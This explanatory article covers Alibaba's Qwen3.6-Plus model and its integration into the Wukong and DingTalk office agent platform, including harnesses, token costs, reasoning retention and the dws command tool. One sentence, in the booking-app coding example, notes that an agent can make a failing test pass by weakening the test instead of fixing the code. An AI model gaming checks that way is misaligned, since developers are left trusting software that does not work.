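# Alibaba's integration of Qwen3.6-Plus into the Wukong enterprise agent platform

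## What Alibaba announced and which products it involved

Qwen3.6-Plus is a large language model that the Chinese technology company Alibaba released on 2 April 2026. Alibaba designed it mainly for agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In a press release that day, Alibaba Cloud (2026) said Alibaba would add the model to Wukong, its platform for automating office work, and the Qwen App, its consumer assistant. Developers could call the model through the cloud service Model Studio, and anyone could try it on the Qwen Chat website. The company also argued that the model would help turn a first draft of code into a deployed product.

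Wukong is no longer a separate product. On 3 August 2026 Alibaba launched QwenWork, which combined Wukong with two other workplace agents, QoderWork and MuleRun, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Releases New Qwen Model, Consolidates AI Office Tools* (2026).

### How an office agent works

Qwen3.6-Plus takes in text, images and video and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a spreadsheet or press a button. A manager might ask for software to go through a meeting recording, add the agreed purchases to the budget sheet and file an approval form for each one. In its launch statement for Wukong, Alibaba (2026) listed transcribing meeting audio, updating spreadsheets and completing approval forms among the platform's uses.

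To do this job, the model needs a program around it, called a harness. The harness sends the model the manager's request and a description of the available tools, such as ones that transcribe audio, edit spreadsheets and fill in forms. The model outputs a short command in a fixed format, naming the transcription tool and the audio file. The harness runs the tool and sends back the transcript. The model then picks out the purchases and outputs a command to open the budget sheet. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the harness stops it. If the budget sheet is locked, the harness returns the error message and the model can try something else, which a fixed script could not do. A model and a harness working in this loop make up an agent.

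Models process text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one, and developers pay by the token. An hour of talk is roughly 9,000 English words, or perhaps 12,000 tokens. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness normally resends the whole record at every step. If a transcript of an hour-long meeting is added after the first of twenty steps, the model processes it nineteen times, for a total of well over 200,000 tokens, though providers often charge less for repeated text.

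The record also has to fit into the context window, the most text a model can take into account at once. For Qwen3.6-Plus, this is one million tokens by default. Long tasks can fill even a large window, and then the harness has to delete part of the record. The Qwen team's launch post, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Plus*, describes a web-search test, WideSearch, that the team ran with a window of 256,000 tokens. Once the record passed 208,896 tokens, the harness deleted at least 49,152 tokens of old tool results.

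Harnesses differ considerably, and the team used several in its tests. For the SWE-bench tests, in which a model fixes bugs in real software, it used an in-house harness with little more than a command line and a file editor. It ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, in a harness called Terminus-2 with a three-hour limit. For NL2Repo, a test of long programming tasks, it ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and allowed up to 900 turns. Each score therefore depends on both Qwen3.6-Plus and the harness used. Wukong is not among the harnesses the team named, so the published results do not directly measure how well the model would perform for an office worker using Wukong.

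### The products and their users

DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app, is the oldest of the products and the one Wukong depended on most. Employees use it to exchange messages, write documents, hold meetings and request approvals. The "over 20 million corporate users" in the Wukong launch statement are organisations, not people. *Alibaba unveils new AI work platform* (eHangzhou, 2026) gives the company's figures as more than 20 million organisations and 800 million users.

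Employees could install Wukong, Alibaba's enterprise agent platform, as a desktop application or open it inside DingTalk. It could operate the employee's computer, a web browser and cloud systems, with several agents sharing a job. Alibaba also aimed it at very small businesses, offering packages for what it called "One-Person Teams" in ten sectors, including online retail, manufacturing, legal services and recruitment. In these packages, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba launches enterprise AI platform Wukong to automate workflows*, the user makes the decisions and approves the results, while agents select products, compare prices, run background checks and list items for sale. Alibaba also planned to add its own commercial services, such as the shopping site Taobao and the payment service Alipay, as skills, which are packaged instructions and tools that an agent loads for one kind of task.

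Model Studio, an Alibaba Cloud service, lets programmers send requests to Qwen models from their own software. It has no office functions, and customers supply their own harness. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.6-plus*, the model's documentation page, lists text, images and video as inputs and text as the only output. The service accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use for their models, so a developer could run Claude Code on Qwen3.6-Plus by changing a few settings. Alibaba offered the model only as a hosted service. Customers could not download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, although the company promised to release smaller Qwen3.6 models openly.

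Qwen Chat is a website for trying the models in conversation. The Qwen App is the mass-market product. Alibaba launched it on 17 November 2025, and by 17 January 2026 it had more than 100 million monthly users on computers and phones, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Efforts Into New Token Hub Unit* (2026). Wukong, the office platform, was invitation-only when it launched in March, so on 2 April Qwen3.6-Plus could reach far more people through the app.

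### From the March reorganisation to the April release

The model and the platform came out of a company that had just rearranged its AI business. Earlier in March, Lin Junyang, the head of the Qwen model project, had resigned together with three members of his team. On 16 March Alibaba formed a business group called Alibaba Token Hub under its chief executive, Eddie Wu. Reuters, in *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (2026), listed the five units that went into it, and PYMNTS's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Divisions to Power the Agent Economy* set out their work:

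- Tongyi Laboratory builds the underlying models.
- The MaaS ("model as a service") business line builds the technical infrastructure for AI.
- The Qwen Business Unit makes a personal assistant.
- The Wukong Business Unit, new at the time, was to make a work platform for companies.
- The AI Innovation Business Unit explores new applications.

Wu summed up the group's mission as creating, delivering and applying tokens. Sun (2026) wrote in *Alibaba Aims to Become a “Token Factory” in the AI Agent Era* that the change was meant to give the laboratory and the application teams a common way of working together, which they had lacked. What the application teams received had often depended on the laboratory's technical preferences. Under the new arrangement, one executive was responsible for the model, the service that delivered it and the office product that used it. Putting Qwen3.6-Plus into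 Wukong was an early example of the cooperation Wu wanted.

Chen Hang, the chief executive of DingTalk, presented Wukong in Hangzhou on 17 March, one day after the reorganisation. Alibaba credited the product to the new Wukong Business Unit, while Caixin, in *Alibaba Joins OpenClaw-Driven AI Agent Race With Wukong Platform* (2026), named the DingTalk unit as its developer. According to KrASIA's *Alibaba’s Wukong recasts DingTalk as part of AI-native work platform*, Chen reasoned that office software needs to suit a new kind of user because AI is taking over online tasks from people. Earlier in March, Alibaba had also finished rolling out QoderWork, a desktop agent that edits local Word and Excel files, and on 13 March Alibaba Cloud had released a personal assistant agent called JVS Claw.

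Qwen3.6-Plus followed on 2 April, sixteen days after Wukong and about two months after the Qwen3.5 series, which dates from February.

### Was the model in Wukong on the day of its release?

Alibaba said in its English press release that the model "will be integrated" into Wukong and the Qwen App. It gave no date or version number.

According to a second, more definite announcement, published under the DingTalk name, Wukong was the first product to integrate Qwen3.6-Plus, and subscribers could use the model "starting today" in version 0.9.20 and above. However, the site that published it is a weak source. The page ends by offering "professional DingTalk solutions" and inviting readers to book a demonstration, which suggests that the site belongs to a company that resells or installs DingTalk and had copied or translated someone else's announcement. The site repeated the claim in late April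 in a notice about Alibaba's video model HappyHorse (DingTalk (2026)), but this adds little support because it comes from the same source.

The Chinese news site 环球网 (Huanqiu) provides better support. Its 2 April article, *阿里发布新一代大语言模型Qwen3.6-Plus 编程能力大幅提升* (2026), reported that the model was already in Wukong and the Qwen App and that Model Studio was selling access to it. This is probably not fully independent confirmation, because the article and the DingTalk announcement make several of the same points, including the lowest input price, and both may well draw on Alibaba's Chinese press material. Still, a specific version number and a same-day news report are stronger evidence than a vague future tense in a release for foreign readers. Wukong users who had updated to version 0.9.20 could most likely choose the model on 2 April.

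The claim that Wukong got the model first is harder to accept. 环球网 mentioned Wukong and the Qwen App together without saying which came first, and developers could use the model through Model Studio the same day. At most, Wukong was first among Alibaba's office products. It is also unclear how many people the integration reached. The DingTalk announcement refers to "subscribers", but two weeks earlier Wukong had been open only to invited testers. Its version number is also below 1.0, which usually means the makers do not yet consider the software finished.

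Qwen3.6-Plus was one of several models available in Wukong. At launch, the platform already worked with Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, MiniMax and others, and users could add their own models, according to EqualOcean's *Alibaba Launches Enterprise AI Platform WuKong with Global Expansion Plans*. According to the DingTalk announcement, subscribers "can access" Qwen3.6-Plus, which is consistent with its being an added option. Neither that announcement nor the press release describes it as the default, and whether Wukong selected it automatically for users who made no choice remains unknown.

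### Model, platform or data

If a company could swap the model inside Wukong, it matters how much the result depended on that model. The meeting task can fail because the model mistakes a decision for a suggestion, because the harness can't submit the approval form, or because nobody has told the agent which of four budget sheets is current. People at Alibaba have emphasized different parts of the system, generally the part they were selling.

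In its launch post on Alibaba Cloud, the Qwen team attributed the advance to Qwen3.6-Plus's combination of reasoning, use of long contexts and precise tool handling, which it expected to cope with long real-world tasks. An unnamed product executive cited in the DingTalk announcement described competition in business AI as "model capability" multiplied by "scenario understanding", the latter being what DingTalk had learned from years of serving companies. The multiplication implies that even a brilliant model achieves nothing without any such understanding.

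A small test in October 2026, which DoNews published as *一次模型测评后，我开始重新理解WorkBuddy* (2026), offers some evidence for the platform. The testers gave a later and lighter model, Qwen3.8-Flash, two jobs: writing a research report on the phone industry from source material seeded with wrong units and misattributed figures, and building a small matching game. They wanted to use QwenWork but could not select the model there, so they used a plain chat page. The report contained many errors and the game got stuck. They then repeated both jobs with the same materials in WorkBuddy, an agent workspace from Alibaba's rival Tencent, where the model could search the web, edit files and run tools. There it corrected many of the figures, and it found the fault in the game, fixed it and checked the repair. The difference is large for an unchanged model, but it rests on two tasks and one repetition, and a plain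 chat page is a very weak baseline. Because the test compares having a harness with having none, it cannot show that Wukong was better than another harness.

Chen Yusen, the chief executive of QwenWork, stressed the importance of data in a speech on 22 September 2026, which DoNews covered in *在云栖大会，看见企业级Agent的最终形态* (2026). Chen asked how a general model could state "our" gross margin in eastern China last quarter without being told which company "we" are. Greater intelligence does not help a model guess a private fact it has never received, but data alone is not enough, since a weak model can still misread the correct spreadsheet. Chen also had a product to promote, Enterprise Context, which organises a company's records for agents.

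Chen's point applies to one of its first users, Guming, a Chinese chain of tea shops that changes its menu often and keeps its operating rules in documents, chat groups and training schedules. According to 财经网 (Caijing) in *千问办公发布企业级Agent基础设施“企业上下文”，让Agent懂企业懂业务* (2026), a shop assistant who asks how to put up a poster gets an answer that draws only on the rules for that task. A context window of a million tokens might hold many of Guming's documents, including last season's rules, but the agent would still need a way to tell which ones apply today.

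## The Qwen team's case: a model that takes code from draft to finished product

The Qwen team argued that Qwen3.6-Plus could take a programming job from a rough draft to software that a business can use. It concentrated on the model, whereas Chen Yusen blamed missing company data for the failures of office agents.

This argument centers on the "capability loop", which Alibaba Cloud defined in its press release as the ability to "perceive, reason, and act within a single workflow". In programming, the model takes in code, error messages or a screenshot, works out what to change, and outputs a command for the harness to run. The cycle then repeats. Alibaba says Qwen3.6-Plus breaks a goal into parts, writes the code, and tests and revises it until it is ready to deploy.

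The argument is strong. Older coding assistants produced a few lines of code and left the programmer to run them, find the fault and paste the error message back in. A model that can run its own code and respond to the errors will correct many mistakes before a person sees them. Using one model for the whole job also helps. If a vision model described a screenshot in words for a separate coding model, any detail missing from the description, such as two overlapping buttons, would be lost.

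Any capable model in a harness such as Claude Code works in a similar loop, so Alibaba's claim has to be that Qwen3.6-Plus completes it more reliably than earlier models did. The Qwen team was more careful in its launch post than Alibaba was in the press release. The team used the term for tasks involving images and video, and described the full loop as a goal it was approaching "step by step", while Alibaba presented the whole model as already optimised for the loop.

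In its announcement, Alibaba conflates two gaps that a company would have to close separately, using the word "production" for both. The first is between prototype code and production software that real users depend on. The second is between a small AI trial and wide use of AI across the business. For example, a retailer could finish a stock-checking app that no branch adopts, or give every employee a chat assistant without writing any software.

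### What production software needs

Suppose an employee uses Qwen3.6-Plus to make an app for booking meeting rooms. After an hour, the app shows a list of rooms and a button that reserves one. That is enough for a demonstration, but the app needs much more before a company of 2,000 people can depend on it.

| Need | In the booking app | What Qwen3.6-Plus can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Automatic checks that two people cannot book the same room | Writes tests, runs them through the harness and revises code that fails |
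| Error handling | No lost bookings when the calendar service is down | Writes the code, if the request or a test brings up the problem |
| Security | Only the organiser can cancel a meeting | Writes access rules, but cannot guarantee that they are complete |
| Integration | Connections to staff accounts and calendars | Writes the connecting code, but the company has to grant access |
| Maintenance | Repairs when the calendar service changes | Makes repairs on request, but does not watch over the running app by itself |

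The features Alibaba announced help most with tests, because a failed test gives the model something specific to fix. Security, integration and maintenance depend partly on people and systems outside the code. For example, people have to approve access to the staff directory and notice when bookings start to disappear.

Alibaba also described the model as stable, which matters to companies that build products on it. The model's documentation page offers a dated version, qwen3.6-plus-2026-04-02. Developers who choose it keep the same model even if Alibaba later assigns a newer one to the name qwen3.6-plus. However, the dated version has much lower limits. In the Beijing region, it accepts 600 requests a minute, compared with 30,000 for qwen3.6-plus.

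### One change to a program, step by step

Programmers keep a program's files together in a repository. Much of Alibaba's claim concerns "repository-level" work, in which one change affects several files. Imagine that a developer asks an agent to let employees cancel their room bookings. The harness gives the model a command line and a file editor, the same tools that the Qwen team provided in its SWE-bench tests. The job might go like this:

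1. **Read the code.** The model outputs a command that searches the repository for the word "booking". The harness returns a list of files, and the model opens four of them: the database code, the server code, the web page and the existing tests.
2. **Plan.** The model decides to mark bookings as cancelled instead of deleting them, so that the company keeps its records. It also plans a Cancel button, a server function behind the button and a new test. The test will book a room, cancel the booking and then book the room again.
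3. **Edit the files.** The model outputs new text for all four files, and the harness saves it.
4. **Run the tests.** The 41 old tests pass. The new one fails with the message "room unavailable".
5. **Read the failure.** The model searches for that message and finds it in a fifth file, which checks whether a room is free. The check counts every booking, including cancelled ones.
6. **Repair.** The model changes the check to ignore cancelled bookings and runs the tests again. All 42 pass, and it reports that it has finished.

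This example is the best argument for the capability loop, because the agent found a mistake in its own plan, in a file it had overlooked. A model that only wrote code would have stopped after the third step and delivered a feature that didn't work.

But all 42 tests could pass even if the finished feature lets any employee cancel the chief executive's meetings, because no test covers who may cancel a booking. An agent can also make a failing test pass by weakening the test instead of fixing the code. The loop is most reliable when a company already has good tests, but a prototype usually has few or none. So a developer still needs to review the change before the company deploys it.

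### What the million-token window adds

A window of one million tokens could hold about 100,000 lines of code, at roughly ten tokens a line. According to the documentation, a request can contain up to 983,616 input tokens when the model reasons before answering. A single reply is limited to 65,536 tokens, so the model can take in far more code than it can write at once.

The booking job needs little of this space because the agent searches for the files it wants and opens only five. The large window matters more when a change affects hundreds of files, such as replacing the login system that all of a company's programs share. In a long job, it also lets the harness keep old results longer before it has to delete them. After that, the agent may have to reopen a file or may lose a requirement that the user gave at the start.

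Alibaba Cloud recommends the one-million-token models for long documents and large codebases, but says 128,000 to 256,000 tokens are typically enough for standard tasks. The Qwen team stayed within that range in its main coding tests, using a window of 200,000 tokens for SWE-bench and 256,000 for Terminal-Bench 2.0, so these results do not measure how well the model programs when its window is nearly full. The team did report record results in extracting precise information from very long texts, but finding a stated fact is probably easier than noticing that two distant files contradict each other.

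The service also limits how often a customer can fill the window. The limit is five million tokens a minute for the model name without a date, Qwen3.6-Plus, and one million for the dated version, which is enough for about five nearly full requests and about one, respectively. An agent that takes hundreds of steps would soon hit these limits if it sent a full window each time, especially if colleagues shared the account. Alibaba also charges more per token once a request passes 256,000 input tokens.

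### From a picture to interface code

A designer could start the booking app with a drawing on paper. In what the Qwen team calls visual coding, the model turns a sketch, screenshot or design mock-up into code for the frontend, the part of the app that users see.

In models that handle both text and images, software usually divides a picture into small squares and converts each one into numbers that the model can process together with text. The model can then connect what is in the drawing, such as a row of boxes under the word "Monday", with the web code that would produce it, which it outputs as ordinary text. If the harness can open the page in a browser, the capability loop can use a screenshot instead of a test report. The harness sends the screenshot back, and the model can correct problems such as a column that is too narrow.

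Alibaba wrote in the press release that the model could "instantly generate functional frontend code" from such images. The Qwen team was more cautious in its launch post, describing the ability as "gradually closing the loop" between understanding an interface, generating its code and modifying it with tools.

A drawing contains only part of what an app needs. It shows where the Reserve button goes, but not what should happen when two people press it at once, or which employees may book the boardroom. The model has to guess these rules or get them from written instructions. Visual coding therefore helps mostly with making the prototype, which was already the easier part. It contributes to finished software mainly by comparing the page with the original design, which tests the page's appearance.

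The same skill lets an agent operate software that was not designed for agents. The team described the model looking at a screen, deciding on the next step and carrying it out. An office agent could use this to fill in a form in an old program that can only be operated through its screen.

### Keeping earlier reasoning

Qwen3.6-Plus normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Model Studio returns the two separately. With this model, Alibaba introduced a setting called preserve_thinking, which controls whether the model can use its reasoning from earlier turns in a conversation.

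The setting is off by default, so the model keeps only the reasoning it has produced since the latest user message. In the cancellation job, one message started all the work, so the reasoning from the first search to the final repair remains available as long as the harness sends it back with each tool result. According to Qwen's developer guide *Thinking*, leaving it out makes the model less accurate.

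The preserve_thinking setting matters when the developer writes again, perhaps to ask for a way to move a booking to another day. With it off, the model still receives the earlier code, test results and answers. These show that bookings were marked as cancelled, but the reason for not deleting them may be missing. The model might then delete the old booking and lose the company's records. With the setting on, the model still receives that reason. The Qwen team recommends the setting for agents because it can make their decisions more consistent.

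*深度思考* ("Deep Thinking"), a page in Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio manual, gives an example of a model using its earlier reasoning in a later answer. A user asks which message queue (a program that passes messages between parts of a system) would suit an online shop with ten million messages a day. The model recommends RocketMQ, and the user asks why it ruled out a rival, Kafka. With its earlier reasoning available, the model replies that it did not rule Kafka out, and explains that Kafka would need extra work to support two features the shop wants. The earlier reasoning supplied the details of the comparison, but the example is weaker than it looks because the model's first answer had already called Kafka a workable choice, and the page does not show what the model would have answered without that reasoning.

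Keeping the reasoning also has a cost. Alibaba bills it as output when the model first produces it, and then as input each time the harness sends it again. Take a session with 20 user messages, one request per message and 1,500 tokens of reasoning after each. This is a realistic amount, since one sample reply in the manual contains 1,347 reasoning tokens. The last request carries the reasoning from the previous 19 messages:

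19 × 1,500 = 28,500 extra input tokens

The first request carries none, the second carries 1,500 tokens, the third carries 3,000, and so on. Over the whole session this comes to:

1,500 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19) = 1,500 × 190 = 285,000 extra input tokens

The total grows roughly with the square of the number of messages. In a session of 40 messages it would be 1,170,000.

The Qwen team says preserve_thinking can still reduce total tokens "in many cases" because the model does not have to work out the same things again, but it published no measurements with this claim. In the 20-message session, shorter reasoning alone could not reduce the total. With the setting off, the model would produce 20 × 1,500 = 30,000 reasoning tokens. With it on, producing the first 1,500 and resending them 19 times would already use 30,000.

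The saving would have to come from fewer steps. Late in a long job, a single request might contain 100,000 tokens. If the old reasoning lets the agent skip three requests, such as those to open files it has already ruled out, it saves 300,000 tokens. But an agent that makes several requests per message also sends its old reasoning more often. A developer would have to run real jobs with and without the old reasoning to find out which effect is larger. Keeping the reasoning looks better in money than in tokens, because input costs less than output. Some companies might also pay extra for more consistent work.

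Alibaba did not say in the press release or the launch post whether Wukong uses the setting. The setting is also not unique to Qwen3.6-Plus. Model Studio offers it for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Alibaba Cloud included it in Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, a later model that scored higher on coding.

### What Alibaba has not disclosed

Alibaba has not disclosed the size of Qwen3.6-Plus or how it trained the model. The launch post and documentation detail context limits and test settings but omit the number of weights (parameters), the training data and the computing power used. The Qwen team credited feedback from developers who had used Qwen3.5-Plus but did not explain how it changed the training.

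The team was more open about a smaller model in the same series, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose weights anyone can download. It has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. It can also keep its earlier reasoning, according to the team's description reproduced in Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-MTP-GGUF*, a repackaged version of the model. So this feature, at least, does not require a very large model.

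Without the same information about Qwen3.6-Plus, outsiders cannot tell whether it improved because of greater size, better data or more practice on programming tasks. A model that learned mainly from bugs with ready-made tests might do worse on a prototype that has none, which would weaken the claim about finished software. Alibaba's customers can check this only by trying the model on their own code.

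### From a company's pilot to wide use

In an article promoting Qwen3.6-Plus, Alibaba Cloud cited a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that nearly three in four companies planned to deploy agentic AI within two years. Alibaba Cloud argued that agents must become reliable enough to move beyond pilots, and said the model was suited to retail analysis and automated inspections.

The figure comes from Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026). Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025, more than six months before Alibaba released the model. Of these leaders, 74% expected their companies to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, and 23% said their companies already did. Alibaba cited the 74% figure fairly, but it measures what leaders expected rather than what their companies were doing.

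Alibaba's article left out another result that is more relevant to the gap between pilots and wide use. Only 25% of the leaders reported that their organisations had moved 40% or more of their AI experiments into production, although 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months. These figures are the leaders' own estimates, and the share among ordinary companies may well have been lower, because Deloitte's online summary, *The State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), describes the sample as organisations "on the leading edge of AI".

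Deloitte attributes the stalled pilots mostly to work other than writing code. A small team can run a pilot in a few months, using clean data and a system isolated from the rest of the company. To put that system into production, the company has to connect it to its other software, review its security, check that it complies with the law, monitor it and maintain it. A project estimated at three months can take 18 once integration problems appear. Some companies respond by starting another pilot, which is cheaper and less risky than expanding one that worked.

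Companies still faced these problems after Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus. For *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), Deloitte surveyed 501 American leaders between April and June 2026, all from organisations that were at least testing agents. Only 15% had several agents working together across departments on a large scale. Asked about obstacles, 72% said they lacked unified, accessible data, 70% did not feel able to trust and govern agents, and 67% found integration too costly and complex. Deloitte sells advice on all three, so it has an interest in emphasising them, but its findings agree with what Chen Yusen said about company data.

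The Qwen team could fairly answer that a better model would help with two of these obstacles. People may come to trust agents that make fewer mistakes, and much of the cost of integration comes from writing code to connect systems, which is what Qwen3.6-Plus is for. But the model can't determine which of two conflicting customer lists is correct, or who in the company may approve a payment.

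## The DingTalk team's case: office software rebuilt for agents to operate

Chen Hang, who founded DingTalk and was its chief executive when Wukong launched, thought China's real strength lay in combining models with industries and their data. He did not expect the model itself to give Alibaba its advantage. According to KrASIA, he said in March 2026 that China could not yet compete in models and needed time to catch up. He also said Chinese manufacturing would begin to change very quickly if an agent could truly understand a refurbishment drawing from a factory.

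Sun (2026), in *Alibaba DingTalk CEO*, published a longer interview from the same week, in which Chen Hang explained why data mattered so much. Companies keep their most useful data private, so the makers of general models cannot learn from it. He therefore expected each trade to have its own winner, the company that best turned its data into experience. He most valued records of how a job gets done, including failed attempts, which most agents throw away. The DingTalk team built a new file system, RealDoc, partly to save them. (Wukong did 80% of the editing of the interview transcript, so some of the wording may not be Chen Hang's.)

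China's factories may have unmatched production data, but that alone doesn't give Alibaba an advantage, because the data belongs to the factories and Tencent and ByteDance can sell agents to them too. Alibaba's best claim to better access than its rivals was that millions of organisations already used DingTalk for messages, documents and approvals. The general idea has support outside Alibaba. In September 2026, Yicai Global's *China’s Office Agents Rivalry Shifts From Desktop to Enterprise Market* gave the best chances to companies whose AI could understand a customer's business processes and fit into them.

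On 2 April, about two weeks after Chen Hang's remarks, DingTalk's announcement described Qwen3.6-Plus as "on par" with Anthropic's Claude models. A national gap is unlikely to have closed in that time. Chen Hang was talking about models in general, while the announcement relied on tests of coding and agent tasks. Each statement also suited the product being promoted, which was a platform in March and a new model in April.

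The Wukong executive's formula, model capability multiplied by scenario understanding, is compatible with both views. Suppose Qwen3.6-Plus has 90% of the capability of the best rival model, but Wukong scores 0.8 for scenario understanding and the rival's harness scores 0.5. The products are 0.72 and 0.50, so Wukong scores higher despite its weaker model. However, nobody has measured either factor, and the formula gives customers no special reason to choose Qwen3.6-Plus, because Wukong users could select a stronger model and combine it with the same knowledge of the company.

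### From clicks to typed commands

An agent can operate ordinary office software through the screen, but it usually needs a new screenshot for each click, and a pop-up window or redesigned menu can leave it unable to navigate.

The DingTalk team wanted agents to use DingTalk without going through its screens. From August 2025, it spent more than half a year rebuilding the software's functions as typed commands and an open application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use them. The model outputs one line of text, such as a command to list today's meetings, and DingTalk returns the answer as text. AI Programming Lab's *Why DingTalk WuKong Is the Top Enterprise AI Agent for OPC*, a very favourable review, reasonably points out that a command still works after designers change the screen.

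Chen Hang said the rebuild was difficult because each command had to carry the user's permissions and the context of the conversation. He estimated that other companies would need at least six months and hundreds of people to catch up. But *Feishu and DingTalk Launching CLIs is a Practical Rejection* (2026) reports that Feishu, ByteDance's workplace app, released a command-line tool in late March, within 24 hours of DingTalk's. Feishu's tool covered more than 2,500 API functions and came with 19 skills. The article argues that both companies already had APIs and that turning those into commands takes a manageable amount of work. Its author tested neither tool, so Feishu's may lack some of what Chen Hang described. Still, DingTalk's lead was probably much shorter than he thought.

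Chen Hang also said commands use far fewer tokens than the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. He said a model using MCP repeatedly requests parameters and waits for results. When it uses commands instead, he said, it needs tokens only to plan the work, and a program can then repeat an action 10,000 times without using more tokens.

The saving can be very large. Suppose an agent has to add 500 rows to a table and each call, with its reply, adds 200 tokens to the record. If the model makes the calls one at a time and the harness resends the record at every step, the total comes to:

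200 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 499) = 200 × 124,750 = 24,950,000 input tokens

If the model instead outputs one command that starts a script that adds all 500 rows, the job might need a few hundred tokens. The saving comes from the script, because an agent that typed 500 separate commands would save little, and a script could call MCP tools just as well.

### How an agent finds and runs a command

On 27 March, ten days after Wukong's launch, DingTalk published the source code of DingTalk Workspace CLI, or dws. Zhu Hong, DingTalk's chief technology officer, wanted any agent to call DingTalk as naturally as it calls a computer's own commands. Previously, developers had to read hundreds of pages of API documents and write their own login code, which took weeks on average, according to DingTalk.

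The guide DingTalk (2026) published with version 1.0.29 explains how an agent can use a command that is new to its model. For example, a shop manager might ask which products are running low when the stock list is in a DingTalk AI table, which works like a simple database.

1. **List the products.** The model outputs `dws schema`, and the tool returns a list of DingTalk's products and the functions in each.
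2. **Look up one function.** The model picks the function for reading table records and outputs `dws schema aitable.query_records`. The reply names the details that the function needs, such as the table's identity number.
3. **Call it.** The model fills in those details and outputs the finished command, for example with a limit of ten records.
4. **Read the answer.** The tool returns JSON, a text format that labels every value. A record might contain `"item": "green tea", "stock": 14`, so the model does not have to work out from a picture which number belongs to which product.

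This method saves space in the context window because the model looks up only the functions it needs. The dws tool also corrects some common mistakes, such as `--tabel-id` for `--table-id`. With the `--dry-run` option, it shows a request without carrying it out.

According to SourcePulse's *dingtalk-workspace-cli*, dws gets its list of functions from a central DingTalk registry, keeps a copy on the user's computer, and turns each command into an MCP request. DingTalk therefore still uses MCP, but with a simpler layer in front of it for the model. This undercuts Chen Hang's contrast between commands and MCP, as well as the claim in *Feishu and DingTalk Launching CLIs is a Practical Rejection* that DingTalk had skipped MCP.

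The tool grew quickly from ten products in March. Version 1.0.4 covered 12 products with 104 functions, and version 1.0.29, published on 17 May 2026, covered 19 products with 209 commands. Of these commands, 41 were for AI tables, 34 for spreadsheets and only four for attendance. Video meetings were still "coming soon".

Chen Hang had said that DingTalk as a whole might have more than 10,000 commands, about fifty times as many. The two figures may count different things. Developers could also reach other functions through a general dws command for DingTalk's API, and Wukong may have had commands that DingTalk never released. Outsiders could check only the public tool, so they could not verify Alibaba's larger figure.

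From the start, dws worked with Claude Code and Cursor as well as Wukong, and in April DingTalk included it in a connector for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. A company could therefore benefit from much of the rebuild while using another company's agent.

### One task from request to result

In Alibaba's example, a client's email arrives while an employee is travelling. Wukong operates the employee's office computer, downloads the attached file, puts its contents into a customs declaration template the company has used before, and sends it back. Alibaba said this needed no further human input. It did not publish the individual commands, so the division of work below is a likely reconstruction.

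| Step | What the model decides | What the platform does |
|---|---|---|
| Find the email | Which client and message the employee means | Searches the mailbox and returns the matching messages |
| Get the file | Which attachment contains the shipment details | Saves the attachment on the office computer |
| Choose a template | Which earlier declaration suits these goods | Searches the company's files and opens the one the model names |
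| Fill in the form | Which figure belongs in which field, and whether anything is missing | Writes the values and saves a new version |
| Reply | What to write, and whether the form is ready to send | Sends the email and reports that it has gone |

The dws commands would cover only part of this job. In version 1.0.29, the four mail commands list addresses, search for messages, read them and send them. To handle the attachment and a template saved on the office computer, Wukong would have to use its ability to operate that computer directly.

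Commands make the right-hand column more reliable, but the serious mistakes happen in the middle one. If the model picks a template with the wrong product code, every command succeeds and the client receives a faulty declaration. An agent that writes code can find its mistakes by running tests, but a mistake on a customs form may go unnoticed until an official rejects it. A company could add a check, such as comparing the product code with a list of its goods, but someone who knows the business would have to write it.

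Approval forms are a harder case for dws. Chen Hang gave the example of an employee telling Wukong to start an approval for ten million. The model would find out what software and commands the company has, then build a workflow for that request, whereas older software would follow a fixed program. Yet the guide to dws version 1.0.29 describes commands that approve, reject or withdraw existing requests and look up their history, but none that submits a new request. Wukong may have used a private command or the on-screen interface.

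Much office work also follows no set procedure. People use DingTalk largely to chase progress, confirm details, forward files and bring colleagues into a conversation, according to a June 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. A command can send a late supplier a reminder, but the model still has to judge whether a second one would help or annoy. Records of earlier cases, of the kind Chen Hang wanted to collect, could help with that judgement.

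### Several agents on one job

Alibaba Cloud's press release for Qwen3.6-Plus, *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.6-Plus to Accelerate Agentic AI Deployment for Enterprises* (2026), describes Wukong as using several agents, but Alibaba does not appear to have published the design. In many such systems, a lead agent gives each part of the job to another agent, which works with its own record and returns a short result. For an online retailer, one agent might compare suppliers while another writes product titles.

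Separate records stay shorter, which saves tokens and helps the model find what matters. But the agent writing titles may never learn that the chosen supplier uses polyester instead of cotton. Without seeing the design, customers couldn't know how Wukong passed such facts along, whether its agents could use different models, or what happened when two agents changed the same file. RealDoc might have helped with file conflicts, since Chen Hang said it could save versions down to the second and undo thousands of changes.

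### Skills and how much they help

Besides commands, dws contains skills. The main one is a text document that helps the model choose a product, follow safety rules and deal with errors. One of its supporting guides explains how to distinguish similar requests, such as writing a report and creating a to-do item. DingTalk's guide describes skills as text with no program code, but the same package includes 13 ready-made scripts. One creates a calendar event, adds the participants, and finds and books a free room.

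Wukong also had a marketplace where developers could submit skills for review and distribution. Alibaba wanted it to become the world's largest marketplace for business skills. It worked in some form, because reviewers used it. *钉钉悟空 vs 飞书Aily*, on watermelonwater.tech, describes using an "Animation Master" skill to make a video about population change, and the AI Programming Lab reviewer installed a skill for running an account on the social network Xiaohongshu. Neither review shows how many skills companies used or how good most of them were.

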